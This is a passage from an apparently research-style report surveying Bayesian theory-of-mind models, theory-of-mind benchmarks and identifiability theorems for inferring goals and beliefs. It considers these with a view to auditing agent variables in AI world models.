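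The 2005 paper also reports an experiment in which 16 adults watched a mouse run through a box to a piece of cheese. In one condition the mouse always passed through the same unmarked spot, even when this took it out of its way. The first run looked the same in both conditions, and at first people expected the mouse to go straight to the cheese from a new starting place. With each further run they became more confident that it would pass through the spot. The model's predictions shifted gradually in the same way, as successive runs outweighed a prior that favoured simple goals.

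In a larger set of later experiments, reported in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people a small circle moving through a grid with a wall and up to three marked goals, and compared their judgements with four models. The models differ in what the goal variable can contain. In M1, the agent keeps one goal until it reaches it. In M2, the goal can change along the way. In M3, the agent can have a subgoal, a place it wants to visit first. The fourth model, H, is a heuristic that uses only the latest movement and picks the goal in that direction.

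M1, M2 and the heuristic can assign very different probabilities to the same goal. Suppose a walker in the corridor takes three steps towards A and then one towards B. With $\beta = 1$, M1 gives A a probability of 0.98, because it treats the single step back as a slip. The heuristic gives A only 0.12. M2 gives 0.45 if there is a 25 per cent chance after each step that she chooses a door afresh, and one more step towards B lowers this to 0.10.

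In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 short animations. Each paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was at that moment. In the second, another 16 people saw the whole path and rated which goal the circle had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same agent would take from a new starting place. The correlations between the models and people's average ratings were as follows, with each model fitted on some of the animations and tested on others:

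| Experiment | M1, one fixed goal | M2, changing goal | M3, subgoal | H, latest movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal at the moment | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2. Goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 3. Route from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The 0.97 correlation in the first row is limited evidence for inverse planning, because the heuristic does nearly as well. In most of the animations the circle heads for one place and all the models agree. The trials in which the circle went around the wall despite a gap in it are more useful, because someone going to B would have taken the gap. A few moves later, the circle's latest step fitted A and B equally well, but people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic rated them about equal. These few trials are much better evidence for inverse planning than the overall correlation, because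 people evidently took into account a route that the circle could have taken and didn't.

In the second experiment, the models with an unchanging goal had to give the same answer for every point on a path, but people's answers varied. The third experiment counted against the model that explains each detour as a change of mind. That model predicts more changes of mind, but people who had seen several detours through the same square expected another detour through it.

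No single kind of goal variable was best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues found that in each experiment the model that matched people best also made the displayed paths most probable. They suggest that people use the evidence to choose the kind of goal as well as the particular goal. Subgoals have to be limited, because an observer who can invent any number of them can explain any path perfectly. M3 gives a subgoal a lower prior probability, so it takes a long detour, or several detours through one place, to support inferring one. The Scientist AI design relies on the same preference for economical explanations. Whether unlimited data would single out one goal is a mathematical question.

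In the first experiment, M1 matched people best at $\beta = 0.5$ and M2 at $\beta = 2$. M1 cannot represent a change of goal, so it treats the resulting turns as noise, and fitting them takes a lower $\beta$, which means a more erratic agent. If a designer declares a goal variable that can hold only a destination, the model could therefore treat purposeful behaviour as noise, where no auditor would look for it.

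The noise term may also have depended on what the experimenters told people. The instructions for the second experiment added that the scientists studying the agents "are not sure how the aliens decide where to go". The best value of $\beta$ for M2 fell from 2 to 0.5, and the best value for the probability of a goal change after each step rose from 0.25 to 0.65. Baker and colleagues think the wording may have contributed, although the task was also harder.

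### When the agent may be wrong

The circles in the maze could see everything, so their beliefs always matched the world. Modeling an agent with a limited view requires a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent doesn't know the state. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities when it gets new observations, which depend on the state, and uses them to plan. The observer has to infer these probabilities along with the goal.

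Put a coffee machine at end A of the corridor and a tea urn at end B, behind a pillar that hides the urn until the walker has taken two steps towards it. Half of all walkers want coffee, and one in ten is sure that the machines are the other way round. A walker takes two steps towards B, sees the urn, and takes two steps back. With $\beta = 1$ the probabilities are:

| Wants | Believes at the start | Prior | After two steps towards B | After two steps back |
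|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | coffee is at A (right) | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| coffee | coffee is at B (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| tea | tea is at B (right) | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| tea | tea is at A (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

She probably wanted coffee and looked for it at the wrong end. The total probability that she wants coffee is now 0.88. Leaving out the belief variable also makes the inference about her goal worse. A model that has a variable for her goal but assumes she knows where everything is assigns coffee a probability of 0.50, because she took two steps each way.

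Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, used scenes with food trucks to test how people infer goals and beliefs from actions. In one scene, a hungry student leaves his office on a campus with two parking spots and three trucks that might come, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, which never appears in the scene. A model whose possible goals are limited to the objects present could not give that answer.

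Their model has variables for the agent's desires $d$, what he sees $p$, the situation $s$, and his beliefs before and after looking, $b_0$ and $b_1$. For a single action $a$ it computes

$$P(b,d,p,s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1,d)\;P(b_1 \mid p,b_0)\;P(p \mid s)\;P(b_0,d,s),$$

where $b$ stands for both sets of beliefs. From left to right, the factors on the right-hand side cover planning, learning from what he sees, seeing, and the observer's starting assumptions. The noisy-rational rule supplies the planning factor.

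In the first experiment, 16 people rated the agent's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. The second experiment hid the food carts from the 176 participants. They knew the agent's order of preference and that his two favourite carts might be closed, and they had to work out from his route which cart stood where. The researchers compared the full model with two versions that each lacked a part, and with a set of motion cues that had no variables for mental states at all:

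| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Places of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second experiment matters most for a predictor that learns from what people do. Participants knew what the agent wanted, which let them use his behaviour as evidence about a part of the world that only he could see. The Scientist AI would similarly have to use an author's aim to infer whether what she wrote is true.

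The motion-cue model correlates with people's judgements about beliefs almost as well as the full model does (0.77 against 0.78), although it has no belief variable. It uses weighted sums of facts such as whether the agent moved towards a given truck, with ten weights that the researchers fitted to people's ratings. In a small enough world, then, a system can match people's judgements about beliefs without representing beliefs. The match is partly superficial, because most of the cue model's predictions fall into two clusters with little variation inside them, and the model needed 48 newly fitted weights to reach even 0.61 on the hidden carts. Still, the belief correlations alone do not show which model has a belief variable.

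The full model's 0.91 correlation for desires rests on seven types of scenario more than on 73 separate successes. In one type, for example, the agent goes straight to the near truck, and in another it checks the far spot and comes back. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no correlation with people's desire ratings (0.07), though those ratings hardly varied within a type, so there was little to predict. For beliefs, a modest correlation of 0.28 remained. The researchers also left out five of the original 78 scenarios because the agent's behaviour in them made no sense for a rational agent. Those scenarios would have been a harder test.

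A correlation doesn't show that a model's probabilities are accurate, either. If every probability were half of what people gave, the correlation would be as high as if they matched exactly. An auditor who wants to act on "0.68 that she will break the ban" needs a different check to show that the figure is accurate.

The model of the student has variables for how much he likes each truck but none for wanting to find out what is behind the building. He still goes to look, because looking is part of a good plan for getting lunch. Baker and colleagues count this as a strength, since the model explains much information-seeking without an explicit goal of seeking information. But it complicates auditing, because the agent pursues an intermediate goal that has no variable of its own, even though researchers wrote the model by hand and declared every basic goal. An auditor could recover the intermediate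 goal from the plan, but not from the list of goals.

These worlds are also very small. The second food-truck experiment had only 24 possible arrangements of the carts. Finding the best plan in a partially observable world is intractable in general, but approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states, according to the 2017 paper. The paper leaves open whether such models can extend to beliefs that people need language to express, such as Harold's belief that the morning star is less beautiful than Julie wants him to think she is. Beliefs like that would be very common in the text used to train a predictor.

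### Agents that plan badly

The noisy-rational rule allows for mistakes, but it treats each one as separate, and the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best action. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary et al., 2021) points out that models which assume mostly optimal agents can't explain how people lock themselves out of their houses or lose at chess. Suppose forgetting the key is as bad as walking ten extra steps in the corridor. With $\beta = 1$, leaving without it is about 22,000 times less probable than taking it. A $\beta$ low enough to make forgetting likely would also make each step nearly random, so the person would struggle to reach the door.

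A losing chess player can make a different kind of mistake. She plans, but not far enough ahead, so her bad moves look good to her. Under the noisy-rational rule, her defeat is either a long series of accidents or evidence that she wanted to lose. A system that used this rule might conclude that a company whose safety measures backfired had meant to do harm.

Alanqary and colleagues represent different kinds of mistake in separate parts of their model. An agent can confuse its goal with a similar one, stop planning too soon, or carry out an action it didn't intend. They tested the model against people's judgements in two settings, a grid with gems behind locked doors and a block-stacking task. The model explained people's inferences better than the alternatives did.

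Allowing for mistakes makes inference harder, because each kind of mistake adds another possible explanation for the same action. A man standing outside his locked house may have forgotten the key, pulled the door shut by accident, or wanted an excuse to visit the neighbours. In the drug example, an author who praises a useless drug may be selling it or may have misread the trial. Alanqary and colleagues kept the number of explanations manageable by fixing the set of possible goals in advance, but nobody has such a list for motives in ordinary text.

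### Who announced the agent

In the maze experiments, the researchers told participants which objects were agents before showing any animations. They described the circles as members of an intelligent alien species and, in the first experiment, said that each was moving towards a goal. Capital letters marked the goals. The model in the 2005 paper assumes that the world contains exactly one intentional agent, which can change only its own state. The correlations therefore don't measure how well people or models can pick out the agents in a scene.

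Baker and colleagues acknowledged this in 2009. They were working on a model with an extra level that would first compare three kinds of explanation: intentional agents, animals without intentions, and inanimate objects. If an intentional explanation did best, the model would then infer a goal. In the corridor, the extra level would add the possibility that nobody is walking there, as formal tests for agents do. Without that possibility, a ball rolling two steps towards A would get the same 0.98 as a person walking there.

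A list of goals that is too short has a similar effect. If the walker is only stretching her legs, she wants neither door, but the posterior has to divide all of its probability between the two. M3 partly avoids this in the third maze experiment, where any square of the grid, marked or not, can be a goal or subgoal, though the goal still has to be a place.

It is also unclear what a correct answer would be, because the circles had no goals. The researchers made each path by choosing a destination and deciding whether the circle would go round the wall or through the gap. In some animations they chose B and sent the circle round the wall. People at first rated B unlikely, then switched to B when the circle turned towards it. M2's results closely matched people's judgements, and M2 inferred a change of goal, although the destination had been B from the start.

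The inference was reasonable, given what people could see. But the experiments measure agreement with human observers, so a model that makes the same mistake as the observers is scored as correct. In 2017, Baker and colleagues suggested that people may expect others to act rationally even in areas where they don't, and that a model could describe this expectation correctly while being wrong about how people behave. A predictor trained to match human attributions would learn the same bias. To check whether an attributed goal is the real one, researchers need agents whose goals they know independently, such as agents they programmed themselves.

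## Benchmarks of systems built with explicit agent variables

Several benchmarks test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want and believe. Their makers usually generate the stories or program the agents, so they know what each character wants and has seen. They can therefore score answers against the truth as well as against what onlookers think. Researchers can also use the same problems to compare systems that declare agent variables with networks that don't.

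### A hand-built model of what infants expect

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark tests expectations that psychologists have found in infants, for example that someone who keeps choosing the blue toy will choose it again. A system watches eight short trials of an agent moving around a grid, then a test trial that either fits the earlier ones or doesn't. The system is correct if it rates the fitting version of the test trial as more expected than the other version, so random guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

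Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues defined every variable by hand in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Each agent has a preference (a probability of choosing each object) and an efficiency (the $\beta$ of the corridor example). The model infers both, and they persist across trials. Each trial also has its own variables for which agent is present and for that agent's goal and plan.

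Suppose an agent picks the blue object over the red one eight times. If the model starts by counting one imaginary choice of each colour, it gives blue a probability of 9/10 for the next choice. If a different agent enters, the probability goes back to 1/2, because the preference belongs to the first agent. When a wall blocks the blue object, the model removes that object from the possible goals, so a move towards red is no longer unlikely.

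The original benchmark paper had tested three neural networks, two trained to imitate the agents and one to predict the next video frame. The table gives percentages of pairs judged correctly:

| Expectation tested | Hierarchical model | Best of the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents move efficiently | 96.0 | 88.8 |
| Agents keep their preferences | 99.7 | 48.3 |
| Different agents have different preferences | 99.2 | 50.3 |
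| Agents settle for a reachable goal | 99.7 | 81.6 |
| Agents remove obstacles first | 98.5 | 79.9 |

The networks performed at chance on the two tasks that require remembering a preference and attaching it to the right agent. The hierarchical model has a variable for tracking which agent has which preference. The video network did slightly better than the hierarchical model on some of the simpler efficiency tests.

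The comparison favours the hand-built model because its programmers also supplied the rules of the grid, the penalty for each move and the list of objects that could be goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this engineering work the main limitation of such models and expect it to get harder with realistic environments and complex goals. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) reports that most classical systems of this kind have been limited to grid worlds and small simulations.

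In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz and colleagues took the opposite approach: their network, ToMnet, learns to predict agents by observing many of them, and nobody specified what its variables stand for. One part of the network summarizes an agent's earlier episodes as its "character", and another summarizes the current episode as its "mental state". *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, therefore describes ToMnet as modelling the relations between mental variables only implicitly. An auditor could find the summaries for an agent but would still have to decode the agent's goal from them.

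*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a newer design that lies between the two. Its network outputs explicit probabilities for beliefs and desires, and researchers can overwrite one of them to see what changes. But training it requires examples labelled with the correct beliefs and desires, and nobody has such labels for the people who write ordinary text.

### Language models as translators

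Baker and colleagues left open whether inverse planning could handle beliefs that people need language to express. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) began to address this question with a puzzle game in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*. A player wants one of four gems, some behind locked doors, and the keys may be in closed boxes. The observer sees the player's moves but not what is in the boxes, and has to judge statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1."

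A language model is used only to translate the statement into a logical formula. A conventional inverse planner lists every combination of gem and box contents, weights each by how well it explains the moves, and adds up the weights of the combinations in which the formula is true. With four gems and three boxes that can each be empty or hold a red or a blue key, there are $4 \times 3^3 = 108$ combinations.

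A hundred people judged the same scenes. The model's correlation with their ratings was 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for belief statements. For a simpler version, which assumed that players always walk straight towards the gem and ignored detours for keys, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.04.

Ying and colleagues assume that the player knows where everything is, so the variable for the player's belief is always a copy of the true state. The model therefore gives "the player believes there is a red key in box 1" the same probability as "there is a red key in box 1", and it can't represent a mistaken player. This does no harm in these scenes, but an auditor who read the belief variable in a wider setting would see the system's view of the world instead of the player's.

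### How AutoToM chooses its variables

In both of those systems, researchers decided in advance which variables an agent has. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automated that decision. AutoToM takes a story and a question about somebody's mind and proceeds as follows:

1. A language model identifies whose mind the question concerns and which quantity it asks for, such as a belief. It also puts the observable facts on a timeline.
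2. It proposes a minimal set of latent variables for the last moment of the story.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each latent variable, and the program discards the very unlikely ones.
4. It estimates each conditional probability, such as the chance of an action given a belief and a goal. The program combines these by Bayes' rule into a posterior for the quantity in the question.
5. If the answer is too uncertain, the program tries adding a variable, which can be a goal, a belief, an observation or a belief about another agent's mind, and keeps the addition that helps most. If none helps enough, it includes the moment before and repeats the process.

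The program scores a model $M$ for a question $q$ by

$$U(M,q) = -H\big(P(q \mid X)\big) - \alpha\,|M|,$$

where $X$ stands for the observed facts and $|M|$ is the number of latent variables, each of which costs $\alpha = 0.02$. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. It is 0 for a certain answer and 0.693 for even odds between two answers. The program stops once $U$ reaches −0.693.

In one test story, Kavya, a florist, sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey sneaks in and nibbles them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging the bouquet. The program must infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model contains the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes. This model gives a probability of 0.50 because it doesn't determine whether she saw the damage. With a penalty of 0.04 for the model's two latent variables, $U$ is −0.733, which is too low. The program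 then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. She is unlikely to use roses she thinks are ruined, so the probability that she believes they are fresh rises to 0.97 and $U$ rises to −0.195.

With three latent variables, the program accepts a two-way answer once its probability reaches about 0.67. That threshold is fine for multiple choice but low for deciding whether somebody intends harm.

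A more basic problem is that $U$ rewards confidence even when it is unjustified. Take the walker in the corridor with the coffee machine and the hidden tea urn, and suppose the program scores all of her steps. After she takes two steps towards the urn, a model with a variable for her goal but none for her beliefs gives tea a probability of 0.98. Adding the belief variable lowers this to 0.88, since she might be looking for coffee in the wrong place. The program leaves the variable out because the simpler model already passes and the fuller one would score lower. It adds the variable only once she turns back, when the simpler model falls to 0.50 and fails. The rule therefore tends to omit agent variables that ought to introduce doubt. A system that averaged both models with equal weights would have given tea a probability of 0.93 after the first two steps.

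The language model also supplies the conditional probabilities in step 4. AutoToM relies on it to estimate what somebody with a given goal would do, whereas the puzzle-game model works this out with a planner. An auditor can read the names of AutoToM's variables and the numbers that connect them, which is much more than a language model alone offers. However, the reasons for those numbers remain hidden inside an ordinary neural network.

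Choosing the variables for each question seems worthwhile. When Zhang and colleagues made AutoToM use the same set (state, observation, belief, action and goal) for every question, its average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 80.9 to 72.0 per cent. On a benchmark about several people interacting, it fell from 81 to 51 per cent. A world model with the same fixed list of variables for every agent might lose accuracy in the same way.

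### Scores against newer models

Zhang and colleagues compared AutoToM running on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, with GPT-4o alone. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) later tested GPT-5.4 and other models on the same five benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | What it asks about | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM with GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
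| ToMi | where people think objects are | 77.0 | 88.3 | 79.7 |
| BigToM | beliefs and actions in short stories | 82.4 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA | goals and beliefs of someone searching a flat | 44.0 | 75.5 | 48.7 |
| MuMA-ToM | social goals of people who interact | 63.6 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
| Hi-ToM | beliefs about beliefs | 50.0 | 72.5 | 72.1 |
| Average | | 63.4 | 80.9 | 72.6 |

AutoToM with the old model equals or beats the newer model on every benchmark. The test conditions weren't identical, since Zhang and colleagues used only the shortest Hi-ToM stories to save money. In Qian and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, averaged 78.4 on its own. The advantage of declared variables is therefore large on MMToM-QA and modest elsewhere. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM also outperforms large reasoning models.

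Qian and colleagues' UserHarness does better than any of these. It keeps separate records of the environment, what each person could observe, and what each person believes. Fixed rules update the beliefs. For example, a message changes only the beliefs of the people who received it. The system then rejects any answer that would require a person to know something they never observed. It averaged 95.9% with Claude Opus as its language model, 13.5 points above AutoToM, and about 95.6% with GPT-5.4.

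Qian and colleagues also prompted the models to organize their reasoning under the same headings (environment, observations, beliefs, goals and actions). This raised GPT-5.4's score from 72.6 to only 77.7, about a fifth of the full system's gain. Most of the gain came from keeping the variables' values outside the language model and updating them by rule, though each benchmark has its own version of the rules.

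### Mind-reading or bookkeeping

High scores on these benchmarks might have little to do with goals and beliefs. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* that language models fail theory of mind tests mainly because they lose track of where people and objects are. In their system, PDDL-MIND, a language model translates the story into a planning notation with seven actions, such as opening, grabbing and telling. An ordinary program carries out the actions, ignores any that are impossible, and records what each agent has seen and heard. The language model then uses that record to answer the test questions.

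PDDL-MIND declares agents but has no variables for their goals or beliefs. With GPT-4o, it still scored 88.3 per cent on MMToM-QA and 88.8 on MuMA-ToM, compared with 83.0 and 81.4 for the later version of AutoToM. People score 82.5 and 93.5. Benchmark accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a system needs goal and belief variables, the ones auditors would most like to read.

This result isn't quite evidence that the variables are useless. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of the remaining mistakes and found that in 27 the record was right but the reasoning about minds was wrong. In one, Karen opens a microwave, sees chips inside and leaves them there, and the language model concludes that she was looking for chips. An inverse planner with a goal variable should get this right, because a person who wanted the chips would probably have taken them.

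Current models still have trouble consistently tracking who knows what. The forum post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a partial rerun of FANToM, a benchmark of conversations that people join and leave. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 on its strict measure, which requires a model to answer every question about a conversation correctly. The post gives the human score as 87.5, but Yi and colleagues say that figure is a per-question average and that people do worse on the strict measure. The models did relatively well when asked what a named person believes and worse when asked to list everyone who knows something. The gap may be wider in scenes with video and movement. Fan et al. (2025), in *SoMi-ToM*, found that vision-language models scored on average 40.1 points below people in first-person scenes and 26.4 points below in third-person ones.

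### How many agents, and how deep

A designer who declares agent variables has to decide how many agents there are. Most existing methods need to know the number of agents, their roles and who interacts with whom in advance, according to *MetaMind* (2026). These can be unclear even in a short conversation. In one FANToM scenario, Collin explains a family tradition to Elena, who leaves. Nina enters and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know the tradition. A model answered that he thinks she does, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, and the post's author found this reasonable. Each answer follows from a different but sensible list of agents.

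Organizations are harder to represent than individual people. The benchmarks in the table cover only individuals, so they don't show whether a firm should get one goal variable or one for each department or employee. Suppose a drug company's press office praises a drug while its laboratory quietly works on a replacement. A model with a single goal variable for the company would have to treat one of these activities as noise, much as the fixed-goal model in the maze experiments treated changes of mind. Separate variables would avoid this, but an auditor might then find no agent in the model whose goal matches what the company as a whole is bringing about. One reasonable approach is to declare the firm as an agent and add variables for its parts only where they noticeably improve the predictions. For a crowd, a single variable may be enough to predict which exit people will use but useless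 for predicting who will start a fight.

The number of beliefs to represent grows quickly when a model includes beliefs about beliefs. With five people, there are 5 beliefs about the world and 20 about another person's beliefs. A third level adds 80 and a fourth adds 320, for a total of 425. If each person also has one of four possible goals, there are also 1,024 possible combinations of goals.

AutoToM and UserHarness avoid most of this by taking the depth of nesting from the question. If the question asks where Anne thinks Ben thinks the apple is, they follow only that chain. At each level, AutoToM also samples one state that the next person might have in mind instead of considering every possible state. Its accuracy on Hi-ToM still falls from 75 per cent for a simple belief to 55 per cent for a belief nested four deep, while GPT-4o on its own falls from 65 to 25. A predictor modelling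 a negotiation or a fraud isn't given a question that specifies the depth, so it would need a way to determine when to stop.

Even with these shortcuts, AutoToM makes about 30 calls to the language model per question. Asking one question about the writer's aims for each of a million documents would take 30 million calls. *MindZero* (2026) reduces the computation by training a network to output hypotheses about beliefs and goals, with a probability for each, without the explicit calculation. That makes frequent checks more practical, but the auditor gets labelled probabilities with no calculation to inspect.

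### The agents nobody asks about

AutoToM builds its timeline around the actions and utterances of the character named in the question, so it does not need to detect that an agent is present.

The florist story shows that a model can leave out the mental states of other agents. AutoToM's final model has variables for Kavya's goal, belief, observation and action but none for the monkey, which sneaks into the shop and eats what it finds there. That is goal-directed behaviour by most standards, yet the monkey's visit appears only as a change in the state of the roses. This is the right choice for a question about Kavya. But the monkey's appetite would matter most for predicting whether tomorrow's roses would be safe, and the model would represent it only as occasional damage to the flowers.

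PDDL-MIND comes somewhat closer to testing whether a system can find its own variables. In one variant, Yi and colleagues removed the ready-made list of types and actions, which includes a type for agents, and had the language model write its own. Accuracy on MMToM-QA fell from 88.3 to 74.9 per cent, below the 77.4 per cent the system reached with the ready-made list but without action checking. Writing the list is evidently harder for the model than using a ready-made one. But the model had to write the rules for every action as well as a type for agents, so the drop doesn't show how often it failed to recognize an agent.

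Some evidence also suggests that systems can answer a question about a belief without using the same information unprompted. On the hard tasks of *EnactToM* (2026), Gemini-Pro answered 63.3 per cent of direct questions about beliefs but completed only 6.7 per cent of the tasks that depended on such beliefs. On the benchmark's standard tasks, however, Gemini-Pro did better at the tasks than at the questions. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 355 of 440 false-belief problems when they were posed as questions and 209 when it had to act, while GPT-5 passed 338 as questions and 350 when acting. Acting also requires planning, so these gaps overstate the problem for a system that only predicts.

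A direct test would use stories with an agent that is never mentioned. The florist story could leave out the monkey and say only that the roses are damaged on days when the shop is empty and the window is open, and never on other days. The system would then have to predict what happens if Kavya leaves a banana on the counter. A system that infers a hungry visitor should predict that the banana will disappear and the roses will be intact, whereas one that has learned only when roses get damaged would have no basis for that prediction.

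## Theorems on whether data fix what an agent variable contains

Knowing what a person would do in every possible situation is not enough to work out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in a simple formal setting in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In the maze and food-truck experiments, researchers chose in advance how goals lead to actions, so the model only had to infer the goal. If a system has to learn both from data, very different goals fit the same behaviour equally well, so the data do not determine what belongs in the goal variable.

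### Three explanations for always stepping left

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy $\pi$, which is a choice of action for every state. The planner includes all of the agent's skill and biases. A planner and reward function together explain the agent if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume the observer already knows the environment and the complete policy, so watching for longer would not help.

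Suppose the woman in the corridor steps left from every position. Her whole policy fits on one line, "always step left", and at least three pairs explain it:

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | to go left |
| takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | not to go left |
| steps left whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | nothing |

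The three pairs make the same prediction at every position, so no observation can change their relative probabilities. A system that starts with probabilities of 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09 will still have them after a million steps. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls such theories "prediction-identical". Anyone who only wants to predict her next step can use whichever pair is most convenient. But the choice matters to someone who wants to help her, because a lift to the left end of the corridor would give her what she wants under one pair and thwart her under another.

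The noisy-rational choice rule from the corridor example has the same ambiguity. The rule depends on $\beta$ and the action values $Q$ only through their product $\beta Q$, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability the same. A negative $\beta$ describes someone who prefers worse actions, and the psychologists excluded it by assumption.

A planner that ignores its input and always returns "step left" fits her behaviour with any reward function, even one for reaching the right-hand door. This proves that behaviour alone places no restriction on the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this proof with an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues on how much loss can come from not knowing the reward. Whatever an assistant does on her behalf, some reward function consistent with her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

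### Why simplicity does not settle it

If an agent always goes left, the explanation that it wants to go left and acts accordingly seems simpler than the explanation that it hates going left and always chooses badly. The Scientist AI design relies on a similar preference for short explanations, so it matters whether that preference can identify the intended combination of goal and decision process.

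Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces something. Running the planner on the reward function yields the policy, so no explanatory pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Only a few extra lines are needed to turn that program into a pair like those in the table. For the reflex, these lines add a reward of zero and a planner that ignores it. For the planner that takes the highest reward, they assign a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy would choose and 0 to the others. These artificial pairs are therefore about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing the pair that people would consider correct adds roughly two minus signs to its program.

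A difference of a few bits still matters. If the reversed pair takes ten more bits to write down, it starts out about a thousand times less probable, and no later evidence will improve its odds. But the size of the difference, and even its direction, depends on the programming language. For example, the corridor model assigns penalties to steps, so a planner that minimizes the total is sensible there. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which these small constructions are short, and acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

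The more serious problem is that the intended explanation of a real person is probably much longer than the artificial ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this but don't prove it. A good explanation has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wanted. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from participants' social security numbers affected how much the participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such details. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about the rational choice in well-known decision puzzles. The policy doesn't contain these judgements, so the explanation needs extra bits for them. With a hundred extra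 bits, its prior probability would be about $10^{30}$ times lower than that of the reflex.

Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem, because the reflex takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but it would still allow a pair that uses the reflex in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the other half, so that each part contains some of the complexity. Nothing suggests that the intended pair would be simpler than this mixed one.

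### Writing an agent out as an ordinary mechanism

Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with machines that serve human preferences, but their reflex also shows how a world model can represent an agent's behavior without using the variable declared for that agent. As with the garden valve in the lawn example, one can write a planner with a fixed goal as an ordinary mechanism, $P(\text{action} \mid \text{situation})$, that doesn't mention the goal. If the woman wants door A, which is on the left, and $\beta = 1$, the mechanism for her next step is "left with probability 0.88", and the variable for her goal can stay empty.

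If nobody knows which door she wants, the mechanism has to depend on her earlier steps. Starting from even odds, the probability that her next step goes left is 0.50 at first, 0.79 after one step left and 0.87 after two. A table of such figures for every possible history of 20 steps would have about a million rows. A much shorter way to get the same numbers is to keep a count of her left steps minus her right steps, which a programmer might call "drift". With $\beta = 1$, the logarithm of the odds that she wants door A is exactly twice this count:

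$$\log \frac{P(\text{wants A})}{P(\text{wants B})} = 2 \times \text{drift}$$

The drift variable therefore contains everything that a goal variable would, though its name suggests the motion of an object, such as a ball on a sloping floor. An auditor who knew the formula could recover the 0.98 from a drift of 2, but one who looked only at the variables tagged as agents would not find it.

Leaving out the goal does more harm when the surroundings change. If she is in a maze of 20 squares, each of which can be floor or wall, there are about a million possible layouts, and a table of her behaviour needs rows for all of them. If a system learned the table from observation, nearly all the rows would be blank, and it could not predict her behaviour in a layout it had never seen. A program that works out the shortest path to her goal covers every layout in a few lines. The need to predict new cases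 and the preference for short descriptions therefore both strongly favour the program over the table.

They count much less against a planning program under another name. The program that computes the path can sit inside the mechanism for "step", with the goal written into it as a constant. The artificial pairs were short for the same reason. The shortest program for a complicated policy may well contain a planner and a goal, and calling that program a reflex doesn't make it longer. A missing label may still add some bits, for instance if the model could otherwise reuse one planner for many agents, but that is an argument about probabilities.

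Training for predictive accuracy doesn't ensure that the variable declared for the agent represents it, either. The model with a goal variable and the model with drift assign the same probability to every observation, so they get the same training loss. A designer who wants the goal in a particular variable has to add something that distinguishes the models, such as a rule about which mechanisms may contain planning, or training examples with labelled goals.

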